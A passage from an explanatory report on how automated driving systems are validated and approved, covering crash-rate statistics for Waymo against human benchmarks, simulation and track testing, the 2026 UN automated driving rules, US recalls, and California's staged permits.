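One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Proving an improvement can take many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates from RAND (5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate), the car maker Volvo (5 billion for a 50% improvement) and the supplier Mobileye (30 billion for 99.9%). The paper argues that all three rely on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

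The objection matters only when few deaths are expected. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 43 fatalities, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well. For a fleet 80% safer, the same formula requires only about 78 million miles, in which the expected number of deaths is 0.17. But even if no deaths occurred over that distance, the upper bound on the fleet's fatality rate would be 3.8 per 100 million miles, three and a half times the human rate.

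### Why common events need fewer miles

The 3/n rule also shows how much sooner a fleet can produce evidence about less severe harm. The human injury and airbag rates below come from Waymo's safety data page, and the fatal crash rate comes from Teoh and colleagues. All these rates exclude freeways.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
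| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Vehicle involved in a fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Death, national rate used by RAND | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The last two rows differ partly because one counts vehicles and the other counts people. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as two vehicles in a fatal crash but one death. Waymo warns about a similar error. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so an analyst who counts every crashed vehicle in a driverless fleet, but counts each human crash only once, will make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

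Real fleets do have injuries, so analysts compare their rates with those of human drivers instead of waiting for an injury-free record. The number of miles they need falls as events become more common and as the gap between the two rates grows. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the less severe events. Making the human sample larger hardly helps once it is already large. Waymo shows that comparing its fleet with drivers in a few big cities gives almost the same confidence interval as comparing it with the whole country, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

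### Driverless cars against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires from operators. Compared with the human benchmarks, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

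Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over that distance, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the human benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Journal reviewers have examined the methods but not these newer figures.

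Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, in a preprint that hasn't yet passed peer review. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They had to make two sets of crash records comparable, because operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while people often don't call the police even after an injury. So three researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

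They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver on board, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Waymo crashed less often per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
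| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hits a car from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower. But the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists include 1, so these results can't show whether Waymo was better or worse for either group. A regulator worried that harm might shift to people outside cars would have learned little from 50 million miles. Waymo's later figures are more informative. They include 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65.

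The study is not fully independent, because its mileage data come from Waymo. The police question is also subjective, although the researchers checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They counted every "maybe" as a crash, which if anything made Waymo look worse.

### Which human drivers?

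The choice of human benchmark can affect a safety comparison as much as how well the automated car drives. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland, and count only crashes in police records.

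Both choices are defensible. Waymo's present rate across all its cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 55% below even the lower human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues calculate for their four urban areas. This is only a rough check because it mixes two sets of definitions, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it has one.

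Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a driverless service "safe". The human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it doesn't show how well people could drive. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel locally, so their crash rate can't be calculated. On Waymo's figures, the company's advantage would disappear only if careful drivers had fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. That may be unlikely, but these studies can't rule it out. They provide much stronger support for a positive risk balance than for equality with a careful human.

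Injury figures are harder to interpret when some of the cars are empty, because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the independent study, 31 had nobody inside. About 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the others. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

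Waymo's vehicles are newer than most, but this explains little of the gap in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance-claims study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

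These results don't automatically apply to other places or companies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the comparisons leave out freeways. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, who do similar work on the same streets, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. The sample was small, with about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies because American law doesn't require operators to publish their mileage.

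### Whether the miles now suffice for deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet was less than four million miles short of RAND's 275 million. It had driven about 100 million miles in the previous six months, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one, even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national figure of 1.09.

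The local benchmark is more favourable to Waymo. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles away from freeways. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were involved in only one, the bound of 1.7 is low enough to show that they did better. If they were involved in two, the bound rises to 2.3, which is too high to show that. The article counts deaths only from June 2025 to May 2026, so the full number may be higher. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

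The mileage isn't enough yet, because the conclusion depends on a single crash and on the choice of benchmark, and the miles come from many software versions.

Minor crashes are more numerous than fatal ones, but using them to estimate Waymo's death rate requires an assumption about the share of its crashes that kill someone. The death rate is the crash rate multiplied by that share. Among human drivers in the independent study, the share was 0.54%. If it is the same for Waymo, a 68% lower crash rate means a 68% lower death rate. But if Waymo's share is about three times as high, or 1.7%, the advantage in deaths disappears. None of Waymo's 64 crashes was fatal, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that its share is below about 4.7%, so the study could not test the most important assumption, that Waymo's share is the same as that of human drivers.

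One reason to expect a lower share is that nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. But a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian may not brake at all, so even a rare failure can kill. The mix of crashes is also different. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, it becomes a smaller share of what remains. In Waymo's latest figures, rear-end crashes make up 48% of injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, even though their rate has halved. There is no reason to expect such a different mix to have the same death rate per crash.

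Serious injuries are a better guide because they are closer in severity to deaths. The drop from 58 expected crashes to about 3 makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people per mile on the streets where they now drive. The inference is weaker for a new type of failure that tends to kill rather than injure.

### What simulation and track tests add

Makers can use simulation to look for rare failures without waiting for them on the road. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and a self-driving car hits the child in one out of 1,000 such cases. This situation alone causes one collision per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, engineers need 3,000 runs without a collision to show that the chance of hitting the child is below 1 in 1,000. The car would have to drive about 300 million miles to meet that many children on the road, but a simulator can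 run 3,000 varied versions of the scene in far less time.

To estimate an overall crash rate, engineers multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance of a crash in it, and add up the results. The frequencies come from recordings of real traffic and the chances from simulation. The estimate omits any situation nobody has thought of, however dangerous.

*TeraSim* (2025) proposes reducing this problem by simulating continuous traffic instead of a fixed list of scenarios. The developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. It crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, which they put at about 2,000 times the human rate. Their human figure seems to count each crash once, and counting each vehicle involved would lower the ratio to about 1,300. They also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the test couldn't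 reveal failures to detect a person.

The result is weak evidence that the simulator can estimate crash rates, though the developers present it as validation. Poor planning software would produce a high crash rate, but so would unrealistic simulated traffic. The developers would need Autoware's crash rate on real roads to distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is useful evidence about deaths that Waymo might prevent, but the sample includes only cases where people failed. It leaves out cases that people would handle safely and the software might not, such as a person lying in the road whom every attentive driver would have seen, so it can't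 show how many new deaths the software might cause.

The maker has to show that a simulator is good enough before its results can count as evidence. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems require five properties to be assessed: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and inputs are sound, whether its users are skilled enough, and whether it suits the system and operational design domain (ODD) under test.

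Track tests supply much of the evidence on a simulator's accuracy. Engineers stage a scene with a real car and a dummy, then run it in the simulator. Thirty track runs without contact would only show that the chance of a collision is below about 10%, so counting collisions can't confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 1,000. The engineers learn more from quantities they can measure in every run, such as when the car first detects the dummy, how hard it brakes and how much room is left when it stops. If the simulator predicts a gap of two metres and the real car repeatedly stops with half a metre to spare, the simulated collision rate is too low.

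The comparison has to cover the conditions in which the maker wants to use the simulator, because agreement on a dry track is weak evidence about a wet street at night. Track tests with a dummy on a rail also don't reproduce the behaviour of a child who changes her mind halfway across the road. To test how the simulator models other road users, engineers can check whether simulated human drivers brake, hesitate and crash about as often as real ones. They can also use the simulator to predict how often the cars will brake hard in a new city, record the prediction, and compare it with the first months of service. A correct prediction would be good evidence about ordinary conflicts in that city, but weaker evidence about deaths. Hard braking is common and harmless, and a simulator can predict it correctly while being wrong about the rare cases in which the car doesn't brake at all.

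## What the certificate attaches to: the product, the organisation or the operation

Crash records, simulations and track tests are evidence about a machine. An authority that accepts this evidence can approve the machine itself, the company that makes it, or a service that uses it in a particular place, and each kind of approval misses different problems.

Approval of a product type covers a design and every unit built to it. An authority that examined the driverless pallet truck this way could find weak brakes or a badly placed scanner, but it would not learn that one customer runs the truck down a wet ramp or that the maker ignores near-miss reports.

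Those reports would matter to an authority that approves the maker's safety management system. The authority examines how the company looks for hazards, who decides whether to fix them and who can stop a release. The approval can also cover trucks that the company hasn't designed yet, which helps when software changes every few weeks. But a well-organised company can still build a truck that fails to detect people in dark clothing, and auditors who read only its procedures won't notice the fault.

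Approval of an operation covers one operator's use of the truck in one building. An inspector on site can see the wet ramp, but she probably can't judge the software and may never hear that the same model hit somebody in another town.

European aviation rules require approval of the product, the organisation and the operation. An airliner's design needs a type certificate, the company that designed it needs approval as a design organisation, and the airline needs an air operator certificate. For driverless cars, new international rules combine approval of the vehicle with an audit of its maker, but leave most of the operation to national and local law, such as California's permits for driverless taxis.

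### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations sets international vehicle rules under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Gardner (2026) reports in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Forum adopted the first internationally harmonised framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The framework consists of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

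According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both the UN Regulation and the GTR apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD). That includes a system that lets the driver look away on a motorway but requires her to take over at the exit. It excludes assistance features such as adaptive cruise control. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The pallet truck is outside the regulation's scope.

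The rules combine two safety criteria from the previous section by requiring the driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft released for comment in January 2026 also contained more specific duties. The American organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists several, including obeying traffic rules, reacting properly to emergency vehicles, not disrupting traffic unreasonably and dealing safely with the limits of the ODD. These duties apply in ordinary traffic, in critical situations and when something in the car has failed.

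None of this gives a number for "competent and careful". Guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers explain how they define and apply the concept, and no approach would count as better than another. The fleet in the last section showed that the choice of approach can decide whether a system passes, so the assessor has to judge whether the maker's choice is reasonable.

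#### What the maker has to show

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the maker needs an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. The audit starts with the company's safety policy. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the company uses this policy to set out its principles and objectives, recognise the risks of its work, describe who is responsible for safety and explain how it involves its staff.

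The wording of this guidance affects how thorough the audit will be. A proposal from July 2026 deleted the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and directed auditors to check that training plans exist and are maintained. Another replaced "effective communication channels" with "communication channels" to streamline the text. The guidance only interprets the regulation, so these changes don't remove any legal duty. But an auditor who followed them literally could pass a company that maintains a training plan without carrying it out.

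The maker also needs a safety case for each automated feature. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a late amendment to the GTR requires the maker to describe whether the feature responds to failures by falling back to a safe state, relying on spare or different components, or switching off some of its functions.

The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The maker has to show that its simulators are credible, and the same amendment requires it to document the scope and limits of each one. If a simulator can't reproduce glare on a wet road, for example, the assessor should learn this from the documents and look for other evidence about glare. Regulators also audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they can run their own track tests to confirm the maker's results.

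Traditional approval requires a vehicle to pass a set list of tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

Regulation 185 still has gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement, and requirements that have no specific assessment provision. An authority could grant an approval without anyone having checked one of those requirements. The drafting group's successor has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

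#### Features with and without a fallback user

The rules treat a feature differently depending on whether it relies on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to drive when alerted. The drafters use the term ADSF-1 for a feature that needs a fallback user and ADSF-2 for one that doesn't. A motorway system that hands over to the driver at the exit is an ADSF-1, and the software that drives a taxi with nobody aboard has to be an ADSF-2.

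When an ADSF-2 can't continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition" by itself, such as a stop on the shoulder or in a parking space. An ADSF-1 can instead start handing control to a person, but this works only if the person is paying attention, can reach the controls and has enough time to take over.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for changes to this part in September 2026, before the regulation had entered into force. They pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They also asked for a requirement that an ADSF-1 stop the car itself if too little time remains or the handover fails. Without that requirement, the system could return control to someone who isn't ready. These requests suggest that drafters found it hard to specify a product whose safety depends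 partly on the person in the car.

Every approved vehicle also needs a data storage system for automated driving, which keeps safety-relevant data for later oversight. After a crash during a handover, investigators need these records to work out whether the person or the system was driving. The United Kingdom also raised open questions about data storage, including what an ADSF-2 should record after it has left its ODD.

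### Two treaties, two legal effects

The Forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The technical content is largely the same, but the legal effect is not.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Approval in one participating country counts in the others | Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law |
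| Who reviews the safety case | The type approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Status | Parties can object until about the end of January 2027 | Established by the June 2026 vote |

Regulation 185 can enter into force on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. The treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation then counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. A country can accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. The notification conflicts with the UN News report, which expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

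Authorities might have to apply the regulation for about two months while the official guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party asked the World Forum to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

Under the 1958 Agreement, a maker that obtains approval in one country can use it in the others that apply the regulation. This saves the maker from repeating the same assessment, but a lenient authority in one country can let a vehicle into all of them. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval from abroad would also need the competence that the regulation demands of approval authorities. The United Kingdom answered that only the authority granting the approval needs it. The receiving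 country therefore relies on the granting authority's experts and may have none of its own.

Some companies develop driving software but don't build cars. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested that authorities could approve a driving system separately, as a part that different manufacturers then install, as they already do with lighting and tyres. The supplier would go through one audit instead of one for each car model. But the requirements are hard to divide between the supplier and the manufacturer, because braking distance depends on the car as well as the software. The two companies may also withhold information from each other, and it is unclear which would be legally responsible. The British paper suggests that the supplier and manufacturer share the requirements for the safety management system and validate the driving system in actual vehicles.

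Under the 1998 Agreement, nobody receives an approval from the GTR itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start bringing all or part of the GTR into national law, and must give written notice, with reasons, if it decides it can't. China's representative has described a national regulation that follows the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. The United States has so far chosen voluntary guidance.

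### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags, and it doesn't need federal approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test cars after the maker has certified them. As Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026, there was no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. A company could therefore install such a system in a car that met the existing standards without showing NHTSA a safety case.

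The main federal check on the software is NHTSA's power over defects. If complaints or crash reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens an investigation. A maker that finds a safety defect, on its own or under pressure from the agency, has five working days to report it, and must then notify owners and fix it free of charge. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, which the maker can fight in court. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk. Waymo's safety case uses almost the same words, but the agency usually applies them to cars already on the road.

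In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permit to run cars without drivers, and about five weeks after the crash Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaves after a collision. The recall corrected the product everywhere Cruise used it, while the suspension applied to the operation on California's streets. Neither step required anyone to have examined the software beforehand.

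Self-certification lets a safe product reach the public without waiting for an official's approval. A recall also responds to what a machine does in use, including failures no assessor would have thought of. But the evidence for a recall may be an injury. This matters more for driving software than for a weak bolt, because the same software fault is in every car from the first day and may cause failures in many places before anyone recognises the pattern.

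NHTSA is now updating its guidance, which would remain voluntary. It opened the project with a notice on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments until 31 July 2027, a deadline it may extend. In October it told the UN drafting group that it planned to release drafts on separate topics and later combine them into one document. It was then asking for comments on which topics to cover. Possible topics include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and how a system obeys the laws of different states.

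### Machinery with learned safety functions

Makers of most machines sold in the European Union, including ordinary pallet trucks, assess conformity themselves and sign a declaration. But the new Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the maker sells them separately or builds them into a machine. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date that a 2023 correction moved from 14 January.

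The maker can choose to have an outside body examine a sample of the design (type examination), approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or check every machine. Under the law, approval of the organisation can therefore replace examination of the product, even for the same component.

The exception doesn't apply if a conventional laser scanner stops the pallet truck and a neural network only plans its route, because the network isn't responsible for a safety function. It might apply if the network decides whether an object in the aisle is a person. But "self-evolving" doesn't describe most trained models well, because developers train them in advance and then freeze them. On a narrow reading, only a model that keeps learning in the warehouse needs outside assessment. On a broad reading, any trained model that performs a safety function needs it, because its behaviour evolved from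 data. The broad reading suits the purpose of the rule better, since a frozen network is as hard to inspect when it goes on sale as one that keeps learning.

When a machine has self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires a control system that keeps it within its defined task and movement space. This limit resembles an ODD, except that the law requires it to be a physical property of the machine, not just a statement in the documents.

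### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities normally expect software developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, but a trained model has no such code.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on a substitute called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the developer has to justify the training data, the training process and the model's performance in its intended conditions, much as in York's method for learned components. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. It leaves out more autonomous systems, and models that continue to learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI.

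In a 2024 roadmap, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes while in use. The FAA wants to start with low-risk applications and extend their use as experience grows. It also intends to work within existing aviation requirements where it can.

Neither document offers a way to certify a machine like a driverless taxi, which a trained model controls with nobody on board to correct it. Aviation regulation is stricter than car regulation here. It can be, because an airline that can't use a trained model still has two pilots, while a driverless taxi company can't operate without the model.

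### Can the assessor challenge the maker?

Approval through safety cases and audits suits a technology that changes quickly. A rule requiring a particular kind of digital map would soon be outdated. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, depend less on high-definition maps. A duty to justify the system's safety applies to these systems as well as to those that rely more on maps. But Japan also warned that end-to-end systems give limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. An assessor would need information about the system's decisions, behaviour and accidents to question the maker's argument.

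When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and developers of driverless vehicles, supported ratifying it but opposed adopting several parts of it as American law. US safety standards have to be objective, so that a maker can tell whether its car complies. The Alliance argued that "competent and careful" has no measurable baseline and that the rules don't specify how much validation is sufficient. It also objected to the draft's absolute rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be obscured and a car can't stop instantly.

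The Alliance objects mainly to audits of the company. It argues that rules about a maker's internal processes set no minimum level of safety and that their results depend on who applies them. Using a third party doesn't remove this subjectivity, it says, and outside testers may lack the technical capacity to judge the system in complex traffic. The Alliance would prefer performance measures and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios.

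The point about minimum levels is good, because a company can follow an excellent process and still produce a bad result. The point about subjectivity is weaker, because under self-certification someone also has to judge whether the software is safe enough, and that person works for the company that wants to sell it. An outside assessor's judgement may be no more objective, but she has less reason to approve the software. The Alliance also concedes that a measurable human benchmark still needs research. Until that research succeeds, its proposal leaves the decision with the maker. The "unreasonable risk" standard it suggests in place of the rule on collisions is no easier to measure.

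Consumer Reports agrees that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria, but draws the opposite conclusion about outside review. It supports the safety case but warns that without independent assessment, the case could become a "self-attestation" by the maker. NHTSA could evaluate the case itself or require independent experts to do so. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members register vehicles and license drivers in the states, goes further and asks for approval before deployment, third-party review, public summaries of safety cases and regular updates based on experience. It also suggests repeating the audit of the safety management system periodically, because a company that was careful when it applied may have cut its safety staff two years later.

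The two sides also disagree about local traffic law. AAMVA wants the rules to require that vehicles obey the law everywhere they drive. It also wants a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones and roadworks. The Alliance replies that traffic laws differ between states, often require judgement and can't form part of an objective federal standard. Both have a point, because whether a car obeys the law in Phoenix depends on the operation there and can't be settled once for a type of car. A federal approval could check that the maker has a working process for collecting and installing local rules, and the local authority could check that the cars follow them on its streets.

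None of the commenters offers evidence that outside review would catch dangerous software, and Regulation 185 has no track record yet. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an experienced authority with the legal power to refuse approval can still miss a fatal design fault when it relies mainly on the maker for information about the product. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House transportation committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from it. This is one case, though, and aircraft approved under similar arrangements have flown safely for decades.

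Car regulators have less experience with software than the FAA has with aircraft, and the 1958 Agreement allows one authority's mistake to spread to other countries. A proposal from the Netherlands in October 2026 would move further towards auditing the organisation. Carmakers would need an AI management system that covers their data, model development, testing and changes, and authorities would not have to run AI tests specific to each product or approve each model update. This would make frequent updates practical, but the auditors might never test the model that drives the car.

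A few tests chosen by the regulator would be a useful addition to the safety case. Consumer Reports found that 59% of American adults strongly support a "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human can. The survey doesn't show that such a test would work, but the test would give the objective result that American law demands, and an authority with few software experts could run it. It could include a person lying on the road at night. The Alliance itself suggests that NHTSA's consumer crash-rating programme could assess vehicles against a threshold. Makers would tune their software to any test they knew in advance, so the regulator would have to vary the scenes and keep some secret. A pass would show only that the vehicle met a minimum, and the assessor would still have to read the safety case for everything the test left out.

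## Staged deployment

An assessor who has read the safety case and run her own tests will usually still have doubts that only real use can settle. The common answer is to start with a narrow permission and widen it if the results are good. Each step is a stage with five parts: the permission, the exposure allowed, the evidence sought, a rule for advancing and a rule for going back. One stage for the pallet truck might look like this, with invented figures.

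| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | One truck in aisles 1 to 4, on the night shift, with trained staff only |
| Exposure | At most 3,000 trips before somebody decides again |
| Evidence sought | How often the truck meets people, and how much room is left each time it stops for one |
| Rule for advancing | 200 meetings without contact, and stopping gaps that match those from the tests |
| Rule for going back | After any contact, or two stops with less than 20 centimetres to spare, the truck returns to a fenced zone the same night |

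The rule for advancing is based on the number of meetings with people because a truck can spend a night in empty aisles, which gives no evidence of how it behaves around them. Even 200 meetings without contact only put the chance of contact below about 1.5% per meeting, by the 3/n rule. Stopping gaps are more informative because they can be measured at every meeting and they shrink before anyone gets hurt.

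Many trials that companies call pilots have no rule for when to reverse the deployment. For example, a warehouse might try a driverless truck for three months and then see how it went. If the truck has bumped someone by then, the manager who bought it can call that a teething problem and carry on. Completing the trial proves very little, because no result would have ended it. With a rule written beforehand, people still have to use judgement, but they also have to explain themselves when they ignore it.

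### California's permits

California has written part of this structure into law. A driverless taxi company needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which controls whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which controls whether the car may carry passengers for money.

| Permit | What it allows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
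| DMV testing with a driver | Tests on public roads with a trained person at the wheel | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, driver training, $5 million of financial cover |
| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | A stated ODD, a communication link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| DMV deployment | Use by the public | Test results for the ODD, compliance with traffic law, a data recorder |
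| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid rides | The DMV permit, a passenger safety plan, regular data reports |

In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles before a car could move up a stage. Driving that far without an injury crash would show only that the car has fewer than about 60 such crashes per million miles, a limit sixteen times the human rate that Waymo uses. A threshold of this size confirms that a company has done some testing, but the company needs other evidence to show that the car is safe.

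California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the rules let the department place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite the company when its cars break traffic law. Targeted restrictions give the state a milder option than suspension, which in 2023 took every driverless Cruise car off California's roads at once.

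California defines what a company may do at each stage more clearly than how much its cars may drive. A deployment permit specifies the roads and conditions in which the cars may operate, but the rules set no general ceiling on a fleet's mileage. The stages continue after a company receives the last permit. In August 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the CPUC had let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego. Within such limits, the company decides most of the stages itself.

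### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published at least an outline of its method for those decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it puts a new release into service. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

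| Criterion | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with every cause above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement has passed its test, and someone tracks the risky ones that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | In conflicts that others start, the car does well enough against a model driver |
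| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, strands itself or crawls, especially near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in set scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could injure someone badly, and how often new ones still turn up |
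| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have judged each escalated bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, and resolved it |
| Risk management | Any risk that stays above "very low" has a deadline and a formal review |
| Field safety | Monitoring can find new dangers in service, and staff can suspend the service |

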